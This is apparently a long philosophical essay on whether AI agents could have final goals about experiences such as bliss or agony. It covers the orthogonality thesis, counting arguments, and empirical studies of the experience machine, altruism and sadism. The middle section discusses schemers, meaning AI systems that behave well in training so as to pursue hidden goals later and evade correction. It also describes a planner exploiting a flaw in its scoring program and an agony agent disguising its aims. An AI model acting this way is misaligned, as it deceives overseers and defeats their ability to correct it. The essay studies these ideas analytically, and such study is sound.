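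This may well reassure people who already care about suffering, but eliminativism does not require anyone to care. An agent could accept eliminativism and set all the weights to 0, and an agony agent could use it to find new places to look for agony.

Kammerer suggests that ethics should rely on something other than consciousness, such as desires. A desire is plausibly whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, so there is a fact about whether a creature has one. An agent that wanted creatures to get what they desire would therefore avoid much of this trouble. But it would no longer be a bliss agent, because it would work hard to give Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans what they want, even though they never feel pleasure. The red agent could not make a similar change, because people can see red without wanting to.

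### If consciousness is a real kind

Realists about phenomenal consciousness can deny that it is vague or an illusion. Kammerer accepts that if experiences have real properties that do not reduce to anything physical, there could always be a fact about whether a creature has them. Introspection could also be accurate about what experiences are like. The bliss agent's goal would then be definite and about something that exists.

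The agent might still not know whether the programs in plan Y were conscious. But if it knew that exactly one of the two readings was correct, it could use the same formula as before, with p as the probability that the neural reading was the correct one. It would choose plan Y unless it was more than 90 per cent sure that consciousness requires neurons, and new evidence could change its mind.

A materialist could also be a realist of this kind if human introspection turned out to track a single natural kind that fits the word "consciousness" much better than any other. Kammerer calls this hope faint but not entirely nonexistent. Even if consciousness is irreducible, it may still have borderline cases. Dung cites an argument by Antony that consciousness is vague on any theory, including dualism, unless its physical correlate belongs to fundamental physics.

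Even if a theory of consciousness makes the goal definite, the result may be unwelcome. Integrated information theory arguably assigns every physical system a definite degree of consciousness, but Kammerer notes that it gives some very simple systems a higher degree than a human, such as a physical version of an expander graph, a type of well-connected network. An agent that accepted the theory and wanted as much consciousness as possible would have a definite goal, but it might fill the universe with networks of this kind.

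The argument that an agent can steer the world towards bliss also requires that the agent can estimate how much bliss there is. Frankish thinks realism about consciousness makes such estimates impossible. If experience is irreducibly private, nobody can observe which physical states accompany it in other creatures. Some realist theories restrict experience to humans, while others extend it even to fundamental particles. If scientists found one property of the brain that explained all the usual signs of consciousness, they would still have to ask whether that property, and no other, comes with a private quality.

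Frankish believes that illusionism makes the facts about consciousness discoverable, because they are facts about how creatures perceive and react. But he also thinks these facts vary by degree along many dimensions, with no sharp line between conscious and unconscious creatures. A bliss agent that agreed with him could find out everything about the programs in plan Y and would still have to decide how much each one counted.

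Realists can reply that an agent needs only rough estimates, and that people's reports are evidence about their experiences even if nobody can check them directly. This is reasonable for creatures that resemble the ones making the reports. An agent that had learned about bliss from humans could be fairly confident about the 1,000 people in plan X, but it would have much less evidence about the 10,000 programs in plan Y.

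## The difference between a possible goal and one an agent holds

Suppose that bliss is definite after all, and that an agent could estimate how much of it each plan would produce. The bliss agent would then be possible, in the way that a chess set carved from cheese is possible. Someone about to buy a household robot would want to know more than that. There are three claims to keep apart:

1. Some possible agent has the final goal G.
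2. Agents made in a certain way are likely to have G.
3. This agent has G.

If this robot has goal G, then some possible agent has it. But G can be possible even if no practical method of building robots would ever produce it, and a particular robot may lack G even when most robots of the same make have it.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that some possible agent has G. On Arbital, Yudkowsky states it in the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", and the agent may come from anywhere in the range of possible designs. Bostrom notes that building that agent might still be hard in practice.

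Yudkowsky also distinguishes two claims about the methods people could actually use to build an agent. The first is that at least one method lets its users choose the agent's goal. The second is that almost all of them lead to the same goal, whatever the users intended. If every practical method produced machines that wanted only to survive, the bliss agent would still be a possible design and the orthogonality thesis would still be true, but people would have no practical way to build a bliss agent.

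### A design that cannot want bliss

Some agent designs rule the goal out. AIXI-tl is a version of Hutter's AIXI with limits on computing time and the length of the programs it considers. According to Arbital, its goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and it would not be easy to give it a goal about diamonds out in the world.

The same difficulty arises for bliss. Let o stand for everything the agent's sensors will ever record, and u(o) for the utility the agent gives to that record. Suppose that worlds w₁ and w₂ would both produce the record o, but 1,000 people are blissful in w₁ and nobody is in w₂. The agent has to give both worlds the utility u(o), so it is indifferent between them. A bliss agent prefers w₁ because more people are blissful there, so this agent is not a bliss agent, whatever function u is.

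A designer could make u an estimate of how much bliss there is, given the record. If the estimate also took account of everything the agent had done, including any tampering with its own camera, an agent that maximised it might behave just like a bliss agent. But the designer would first have to supply a theory of how bliss, actions and camera readings are connected, which a direct function of the readings does not contain.

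AIXI-tl's inability to want bliss is not a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, since other designs may be able to want it. The inability would matter more for predictions if all powerful agents had a similar limitation, which Christiano thinks is possible.

### Counting possible goals

Estimating how likely an agent is to have a particular goal requires a measure over the possible goals, that is, a rule for how much probability each group of them gets. It may well be true that an agent with an unknown goal probably doesn't want bliss, but this doesn't follow just from the fact that very few of the endless possible final goals concern bliss.

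*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain the problem. The puzzle is how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so the question has no answer until someone says how the chord is chosen.

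Goals raise the same problem. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines precisely what it means for an agent to have "randomly generated" final goals. The agent's utility function assigns each of a finite number of outcomes a number from 0 to 1. The probability distribution over these functions must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes how likely a function is. It must also be regular, which means roughly that it does not rule out any range of functions.

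Suppose the outcomes are a universe full of bliss, one full of agony and one full of paperclips. By symmetry, and ignoring ties, the probability that the agent likes bliss best is 1/3. Now suppose we distinguish eight colours of paperclip. There are then ten outcomes, and the probability falls to 1/10, although we have learned nothing about the agent.

A pure bliss agent would also have to give exactly the same utility to any two outcomes with the same amount of bliss, however many paperclips each contained. If chance picks every utility from a continuous range, an exact tie normally has zero probability. A randomly generated agent would therefore never be a pure bliss agent or a pure paperclip maximizer. This doesn't weaken Tarsney's argument, because he wants to represent complete ignorance of an agent's goals and ask whether power would still be useful to it, not to predict which goals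 engineers will produce.

One could instead treat goals with shorter descriptions as more likely. If each extra binary digit halves a goal's probability, a goal that takes 100 digits to describe is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as one that takes 120. But the length of a description depends on the language, so a language with a short word for bliss and no word for wire would make bliss agents likely and paperclip maximizers unlikely.

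### Belrose and Pope's criticism

The best-known dispute about counting goals concerns "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training only so they can pursue another goal later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that a very wide range of goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

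Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about a neural network trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. The network trains on 992 questions, and it could answer the rest in any way and still have a perfect training record. Practically all of the possible ways to answer them get most sums wrong, so by this reasoning we should expect the network to learn nothing useful about addition. In fact, such networks do learn to answer new questions correctly.

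Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fail on new questions by rewarding them for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, yet their parameters were often close to those of networks that did well on both. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, even though many are possible.

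Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule works for the six faces of a die because people design dice to land on each face equally often, but it fails for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice hardly ever balance on a corner. After rejecting the rule, they put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

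Some readers replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted a network's internal settings, which training adjusts, instead of its patterns of answers. Many more settings produce a simple pattern than a complicated one, so counting settings would give correct addition a much larger share and predict that networks learn to add. Another reader asked what the counting contributed, since the prediction seemed to come entirely from the weight given to each pattern. No one yet understands the settings well enough to do the same calculation for goals.

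Another reply is that training will correct a network that adds badly, because the network will eventually make a mistake, but won't correct a schemer that wants agony. Because it wants agony, the schemer would give the right answers throughout training, so there would be no mistakes to correct. This is a good point about systems clever enough to know that they are in training, and the commenter who made it accepted that we can learn almost nothing about simpler ones by counting.

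Carlsmith asked what Belrose and Pope would say about a town of 1,000 people, one of whom is a murderer. It would be odd not to start with a low probability that a particular resident, say Mortimer P. Snodgrass, is the murderer, even though nobody thinks the murderer was chosen at random.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how people actually build the system. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet selection can favour legs fairly easily, and most animals that intelligent have them. On this view, it is reasonable to start with a low probability that a new machine wants experiences of red to exist. But if its makers had spent a year rewarding it for showing people red things,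 that low starting probability would hardly matter.

### Goals that do not last

In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis (2016) accepts that the space of possible minds is very large but points out that a goal can be possible and still be unstable or extremely rare. His main argument concerns the problem of the hospital robot, whose goal no longer fitted its picture of the world.

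1. Pioneering science forces a mind to replace its picture of the world, and so to work out again what its values apply to.
2. Humans usually survive this because they have no single fixed utility function. The person who makes coffee in the morning cares about slightly different things from the person who goes for a walk in the evening, and these perspectives argue and merge.
3. A mind that copes in this way also lets its values drift.
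4. If there is no other way to cope, any mind capable of pioneering science will drift.
5. So a machine fixed on paperclips will be too rigid to make great discoveries, and a machine that makes them will probably not stay fixed on paperclips.

If Gillis is right, a bliss agent that studied the brain deeply enough might end up wanting something else. He also repeats an old warning that people's strategies tend to become ends in themselves. An agent that collected medical records to relieve pain might eventually want the records for their own sake.

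Step 4 is the weak point. De Blanc's method for translating goals is crude, but it lets an agent change its model of the world without merging rival perspectives. On Arbital, Yudkowsky mentions designs for agents that can rewrite themselves and keep the same goal, all of which leave the choice of utility function open. As of early 2017, however, the latest design's running time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considered. A program that takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps needs 256 steps when n is 3 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. These designs are good evidence that stable agents are possible, but much weaker evidence about the agents people will build, which is what Gillis is trying to predict.

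### Values that come with intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence comes with values. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and pain makes it pull back before an injury gets worse. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", because they stop a harmful action before natural selection eliminates the animal. Perception works similarly, since animals mostly notice what could help or harm them, so knowledge and values developed together in evolved creatures.

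This makes one type of goal about experience likely in animals. Natural selection would clearly favor creatures that mind their own pain, and to some extent those that mind their children's pain, but it would not obviously favor creatures that want strangers to see the color red.

Heylighen also thinks that a mind with one fixed goal and otherwise neutral intelligence could not cope with the real world. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe and too many for anyone to examine. Life offers many more possibilities than chess, so an agent has to decide what to ignore, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Animals manage because their values direct their attention to what is relevant.

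The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent must ignore most possibilities, but it doesn't show that only humane values can guide the selection. An unusual goal can direct attention as well as a normal one. A torturer and an anaesthetist watch for the same signs of pain, although they want opposite things. Chess programs beat world champions without examining every sequence of moves, and they care about nothing except winning, if they care about anything.

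Heylighen argues more specifically that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn to continue text written by people, and that text mixes facts with values. He says a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. In his view, the model has "acquired preferences", which it learned from people, but no "inherent values" and no feelings.

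If this is right, a language model is more likely to favour relieving agony than causing it, because most writers do. This claim concerns what one method of making systems tends to produce, so it does not contradict the orthogonality thesis. It may be overstated, since Heylighen himself makes a possible exception for a model trained on commentaries about Bostrom's paperclip example, and many such commentaries exist.

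Bostrom suggests two other ways to predict an agent's final goal from its origin. If designers can give an agent a stable goal, it will probably have the goal they chose, so it helps to know who they are and what they want. If engineers make a digital mind by copying a human brain in great detail, the copy may inherit that person's motives and keep some of them even after it becomes superintelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying, or later improvements, could easily corrupt those motives.

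Inheritance has an advantage for goals about experience. A faithful copy of a hospice nurse would presumably still want her patients to have less pain, even if nobody had defined pain. Designers building an agent from scratch would still need a way to detect pain.

### What makes a goal an agent's own

Suppose a hospital buys a robot whose designers meant it to want patients to be blissful. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for the robot to actually have this goal.

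One answer is that the robot has the goal if it represents blissful outcomes and chooses its actions because they lead to such outcomes.

A system can contain a component that looks like a goal without holding that goal. Belrose and Pope imagine a system for planning surgery in which a language model proposes plans, a second program estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest score. Every decision depends on that score, but the system as a whole need not be trying to avoid lawsuits. It would not propose blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. If it had an enormous number of plans to choose from, it would probably pick one that exploited a flaw in the scoring program, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate.

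Another answer starts from behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them and acts rationally. Belrose and Pope hold a similar view, which they call goal reductionism. On their view, saying that an AI system has a goal classifies its behaviour rather than identifying a separate part that causes it. Belrose later explained that they did not mean to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

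Several descriptions of an agent's goal may fit its behaviour equally well. Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. If the black dots in its surroundings are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will snap at the same things. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which one the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope agree with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg that there is no such precise fact, because people describe goals by generalising from behaviour, and such descriptions are always a little fuzzy.

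Donald Davidson and David Lewis proposed principles for choosing between interpretations. Davidson thought that an interpreter should try to see the other person as consistent, mostly right and fond of what is good, by the interpreter's own standards. This is sensible with people, but it would make the agony agent hard to recognise. If a robot hurt its patients, a charitable interpreter would first suppose that it had made a mistake or was attempting an unfamiliar treatment, and a clever agony agent would have good reason to encourage that belief.

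Lewis added that, other things being equal, we should attribute desires for natural things. If a man born on a Tuesday tries to stay alive, his behaviour fits a desire for a long life. It fits equally well a desire to live a long time unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis thought we should attribute the first desire. His principle can also give us a reason to attribute a desire for bliss rather than for some contrived mixture of bliss and smiles. But if Kammerer is right that "consciousness" fits a neural kind and a functional kind equally well, we cannot use the principle to decide which of them a bliss agent wants more of.

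A third answer is that an agent holds the goals it endorses on reflection. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who wants a drug but also wants this desire not to move him to act. When he takes the drug anyway, he is, in a sense, not doing what he wants. Likewise, someone who felt a thrill at other people's pain, and was ashamed of it, might not hold their pain as a goal.

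Suppose the hospital robot has always worked to produce smiles. A doctor tells it that some smiling patients are miserable, and it replies that smiles were never the point and asks her to repair it. If its goal is whatever guided its decisions, it wanted smiles until then, but if its goal is what it endorses, it wanted bliss all along and was bad at pursuing it. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about one's desires is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should determine what the person really wants. A language model might also express an endorsement only because it has learned what a caring person would say. For patients, what guides the robot's decisions matters most, since an endorsement that never changed the robot's actions would not help them.

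### Telling bliss from its signs

Three hypothetical agents can each spend a pound to bring about any of four situations. One agent wants bliss, one wants people to report that they are blissful, and one wants smiling faces to exist, whether on people or in pictures.

| Situation | Wants bliss | Wants reports of bliss | Wants smiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concert delights 100 people, who smile and say they are blissful | pays | pays | pays |
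| A drug gives bliss to 100 patients with paralysed faces, who type that they are blissful | pays | pays | refuses |
| A director hires 100 bored actors to say, with straight faces, that they are blissful | refuses | pays | refuses |
| A factory prints smiling faces on 100 paper bags | refuses | refuses | pays |

Most situations, like the concert, don't reveal which goal an agent holds. Any of these agents might run an excellent hospital for years without facing a choice that revealed its goal. Spending those years acquiring money and influence would reveal even less, because an agony agent would have a use for them too. Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most final goals.

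The goals can lead to different choices in unusual situations, but an agent's choices also depend on its beliefs. An agent that wanted bliss might pay for the paper bags because it believed that anything with a smiling face was happy. One could test this by telling it that paper bags don't feel anything. It would then stop paying if it wanted bliss, but not if it wanted smiles.

This also answers an objection to Yudkowsky's story about a machine that fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. Heylighen reports that Bill Hibbard and others think a machine that reduced happiness to smileys could hardly be intelligent. The objection is fair if the machine is trying to make people happy, but a machine that wants smiley faces has not confused them with happiness, even if its designers did.

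Designers can sometimes remove the confusion during training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program playing a video game was supposed to learn to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the program learned to go right instead. When the researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the problem went away.

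For smiles, designers could similarly include miserable people who smile and happy people who don't. To separate bliss from reports of bliss, they would need examples of people who say they are blissful but aren't. They could hire actors, who would admit to acting if asked afterwards, but the designers would then be using one report to correct another. A machine trained this way might learn to want sincere reports, or reports that people don't later take back, rather than bliss.

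### If experience has no effects

In principle, there is always some situation in which bliss or smiles occur without the other. But on one theory of consciousness, epiphenomenalism, pain and its physical basis would always occur together. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity causes experiences but that experiences cause nothing. On this view, when someone burns a hand, the injury produces a brain state, B, that causes both the scream and the pain, and the pain contributes nothing to the scream.

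Suppose one agent wants pain to exist, another wants B to exist, and by a law of nature pain occurs wherever B occurs and nowhere else. Nobody can then offer either agent pain without B, or B without pain. If both agents know the law, they will make the same choices in every situation that could arise.

One could still ask them about impossible situations. The agent that wants pain might say that it has no interest in Piotr's zombie twin, who is in state B and feels nothing, while the other agent might say that the twin would do just as well. But on this theory, pain has never influenced what anyone says. In a universe physically identical to ours but without any experience, each agent would give the same answer as it does here, for the same physical reasons. Their answers therefore show that they describe their goals differently, but not that either goal is about a feeling.

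Uncertainty doesn't separate the agent that wants pain from the agent that wants B either. Suppose the first thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B hurts when it occurs in a computer. It will count each computer in state B as half a pain. The second might care half as much about B in computers, and it would then make the same choices. New evidence about whether computers feel pain would normally change only the first agent's choices, but if pain has no effects, no instrument could detect it.

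Epiphenomenalism is a minority view, and if pain has effects of its own, there may be situations that separate it from B. Belrose and Pope hold that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation, since a difference that never showed in behaviour would have no practical consequences. If pain has no effects of its own, it follows that the two agents have the same goal, unless one counts situations with different laws of nature. Both agents would cause exactly the same amount of pain, so their victims would have no stake in whether the goals differ. A philosopher could still insist that wanting a feeling is different from wanting a brain state, even if nobody could ever tell.

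## What people and AI models turn out to value

Most people and most chatbots say they would like others to suffer less, but saying so is weak evidence of a final goal. Someone may say it to be polite, or may want cheerful colleagues only because they are easier to work with. Consistent choices are better evidence, particularly when the chooser gives something up to make them and when only concern for the experience itself could explain them.

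### Nozick's machine

The best-known attempt to find out whether people want anything besides experiences is a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He asks whether you should plug in for life.

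Nozick tries to remove some distractions in his 1989 version of the thought experiment, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces in *The Experience Machine*. You would forget that you had plugged in, so knowing the experiences weren't real would not spoil the pleasure. Friendly, trustworthy aliens supply the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so you wouldn't need to stay behind to help anyone.

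As evidence about goals, the thought experiment works like this:

1. The machine would give people more pleasant experiences than they would otherwise have.
2. Someone whose only final goal was to have pleasant experiences would therefore plug in.
3. Most people would refuse.
4. So most people have some other final goal, such as really writing the novel.

Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue that pleasure is not the only thing that is good for us. That requires a further step from what people want to what is good for them, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, something can matter to most people without being valuable. The argument about goals doesn't need this step, since it concerns only what people want.

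Someone who refuses to enter the experience machine may still want pleasant experiences for their own sake, as long as she also wants something else. She may even care only about experiences, if some of them are other people's. For example, the bliss agent, unlike the egoist, would stay outside the machine if it could make more creatures happy by doing so.

### How people answered

Several researchers have tested Nozick's guess that most people would refuse to plug into an experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the story. In one version, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must now choose permanently between life inside the machine and life outside it. The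 students had to say which would be best for Boris.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that he told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were in a maximum security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

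In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) reused the story of Boris but made both lives equally happy. In a later survey, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered people a machine for themselves. He told a second group that all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, and that any further contact with them would be only with simulations.

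| Study | Situation | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original story | 79 | 16% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, who was happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life unknown | 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
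| Weijers (2019) | A machine for oneself | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers (2019) | The same, after family and friends have left | 101 | 68% |

In another study, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that would make them feel as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the difference partly to the pill leaving people able to perceive the real world. People who accepted the pill but refused the machine were apparently willing to have feelings that didn't fit their circumstances, as long as the circumstances were real.

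### Keeping things as they are

De Brigard thought that people who refuse the machine may just prefer the life they have, and may not care much about reality. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. It would explain why his students were much less eager to leave a machine than Weijers's students were to stay out of one. It would also explain why 59 per cent stayed in when a fourth version of his story stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew.

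His groups were very small. One more student chose to leave for an unknown life than for Monaco, but that difference is too small to be meaningful. With 24 people, a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure from about 30 to 70 per cent. The contrast with the prison case is too large to be chance, though, and shows that many people would give up reality to avoid a miserable life.

Weijers's versions suggest roughly how much the status quo matters. The share of people choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher for the story of Boris than for Nozick's story. According to Weijers's later summary, about 16 points came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from asking about a stranger, and 12 from saying that the stranger had already lived in both places. Only the last change was aimed purely at the status quo, although choosing for a stranger probably reduces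 its influence too.

The philosopher Basil Smith objected that wanting to keep one's life need not be a bias, because leaving it means losing particular people and places. The 2019 survey supports him, since the share refusing the machine fell from 58 to 32 per cent once family and friends had gone. Those who changed their minds could not have been refusing for the sake of reality itself, which was still available, and seem instead to have wanted the people in it.

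Rowland's result suggests that reality matters to people as well. When Boris would be equally happy either way, 73 of 81 people said he should choose the real life, and most of them explained that reality mattered in itself. Participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious mistake. But Rowland asked everyone for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who saw no difference would also have split about evenly between the two answers.

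Rowland suggests that many people want both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This fits most of the table. It explains why nearly everyone prefers a real life to an equally happy simulated one, and a happy simulated life to life in a real prison.

### Distrust of the machine

Some people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they don't believe the story. In Weijers's first study, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as that the machine might break down. Philosophers are no better at imagining the story properly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to do so, as did 39 per cent of the other people who chose it. Löhr also notes in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who reject the machine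 would advise a stranger to enter it.

These answers are weak evidence about final goals. Someone who wants only pleasure might refuse the machine because they think it will break down and expect more pleasure elsewhere.

Other answers that researchers set aside are more informative about people's final goals. One of Löhr's philosophers wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", and one of Weijers's students mentioned responsibilities to others. Nozick had told readers to ignore such responsibilities because he was asking what is good for the person who plugs in. But a refusal to abandon one's son is some of the best evidence available that people's final goals extend beyond their own experiences. It doesn't show whether the parent wants the son to feel happy or wants something else for him, such as a good education.

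Smith also argued that nobody filling in a questionnaire can take on the state of mind of someone who faces the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm people may be better judges of what is valuable. That may be so, but it doesn't help predict what they would do if they faced the choice. Several of the surveys also asked only what would be best for someone, and a person may think the machine would be best for her and still not want it.

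### Preferences about other people's experiences

Economists have asked more directly whether people care about what others experience or about what is true. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants choose on behalf of someone whose beliefs might not match the facts. Of the participants, 42 per cent chose as if the other person's welfare didn't depend on that person's beliefs, 22 per cent as if it depended only on those beliefs, and 29 per cent as if both beliefs and facts mattered. These choices suggest that people differ a great deal. But a belief is not a feeling, so even the 22 per cent may not have been trying to produce any particular experience.

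Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that Nozick's machine offers much more than pleasure, because people inside it could still pursue truth or beauty. When she asked about a machine that provides only pleasure, people widely rejected it. So even those who would accept Nozick's machine may not resemble the bliss agent. They may want the whole experience of climbing a mountain, including the cold feet, and not just the pleasure of reaching the top.

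### Yudkowsky's pill

In his essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recounts a conversation with the futurist Gregory Stock, who had predicted that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he would never take one. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that science couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky said he would therefore make sure never to try them.

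He concludes that he wants some things that nobody's feelings can supply, though he thinks feelings matter too. A discovery has its full value for him only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. His goal is therefore partly about experience, and a universe full of correct theories with nobody to appreciate them would not satisfy it.

A psychological hedonist, who believes that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, can answer that Yudkowsky refuses the pill because the idea of it makes him miserable. Matthew Silverstein defends a view of this kind in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that pleasure shapes how all our desires form, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The encyclopedia accepts a weaker version. People put off going to the dentist to avoid a little distress today, and distress at the thought of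 the machine may influence them in the same way.

But a desire that arose because of pleasure need not be a desire for pleasure. A woman who came to love the sea on happy childhood holidays may now spend her weekends picking up rubbish from beaches, even though she hates doing it, because she wants the sea to be clean.

Suppose a mother must choose between two outcomes. In one, her daughter lives, but surgeons alter the mother's memory so that she believes her daughter is dead. In the other, her daughter dies, but the mother believes she is alive and well. Most parents would presumably choose the first, although it would make them much less happy. A hedonist can reply that they would choose it because doing so feels better at that moment. Suppose, then, that a drug would let the mother choose the second outcome without distress. If she wanted only to feel better, she should take the drug,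 but it is hard to imagine many parents doing so.

The hedonist may insist that an unconscious wish for pleasure explains this choice too, but then it is unclear what choice could count against the theory. Others define "happiness" as getting what one wants. That definition makes the theory true, but it also means that a paperclip maximizer wants happiness and gets it from paperclips.

### Helping Elaine

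Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to test this question experimentally in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). Each of 44 students watched what appeared to be live television of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks, but was actually a recording of an actress. The students could offer to take her place. Some believed that if they didn't, they would have to watch all ten rounds of shocks, while others believed they could stop watching after two.

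Someone who wants only to end her own distress can easily do so by leaving, if she is free to go. The students who had been told that Elaine was very unlike them behaved consistently with that motive: 64 per cent helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 18 per cent helped when they could leave. Among those who believed that Elaine was like them, which was meant to make them feel for her, 82 per cent helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching and 91 per cent when they could leave.

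This is better evidence than a questionnaire, because the students thought they were volunteering for real shocks. It suggests that some of them wanted Elaine's pain to stop, and not just their own discomfort at seeing it. But each group had only 11 students, and some might have helped because they expected to feel guilty if they left. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that people in such experiments help to relieve their own sadness. Batson had considerable success in excluding explanations like these with further experiments, but he did not persuade everyone.

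Even if he is right, the students may have wanted Elaine to be safe rather than free from pain. She could have one without the other only if, for instance, a drug could stop the shocks from hurting without stopping the shocks.

### Sadism

Some people may want strangers to suffer. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus studied people with mild sadistic tendencies in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). They asked 71 participants to choose one of four unpleasant jobs. Nine chose to put a hand in ice water, 24 to clean dirty toilets, 19 to help someone kill bugs, and 19 to kill the bugs themselves by dropping them into what looked like a grinder. The bugs had names and the machine made a crunching noise, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs safe.

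People who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadism were more likely to choose the job of killing bugs. Among sadistic participants, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who chose other jobs. In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise, but some had to do a boring task first. People with various unpleasant traits used the noise when no task was required, but only sadism predicted a willingness to do the task.

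Later studies have found much the same connection. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) combined eight studies with 2,255 participants and found that more sadistic people were more aggressive towards innocent people as well as people who had provoked them. They enjoyed the aggression at the time, provided they thought the victim was suffering, but felt worse afterwards. Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues (2021) found that boredom also makes sadistic behaviour more likely. They showed people a film and gave them a grinder and some maggots. Thirteen people tried to shred maggots, and 12 of them were watching a very dull film.

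Some of these people not only said they liked cruelty but gave something up for the chance to be cruel. But the experiments don't show whether they wanted the pain to exist or only wanted to enjoy it. Their enjoyment depended on the victim's suffering, which shows only that they couldn't get it any other way, much as a chess player can't get the thrill of winning unless an opponent loses.

To separate the two, an experimenter could offer sadists the same pleasure in a pill, or see whether they would pay, as the agony agent would, to have a stranger hurt even if they knew they would immediately forget about it and never find out what happened. None of these studies offered either choice, so they don't show whether anyone resembles the agony agent.

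People will give up a lot to take revenge, but they seem to want more than the offender's suffering. Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues (2011) found that people who took revenge were satisfied mainly when the offender showed that he understood why they had done it. If they had wanted only suffering, an offender who suffered without understanding should have satisfied them just as well.

### Points and pain

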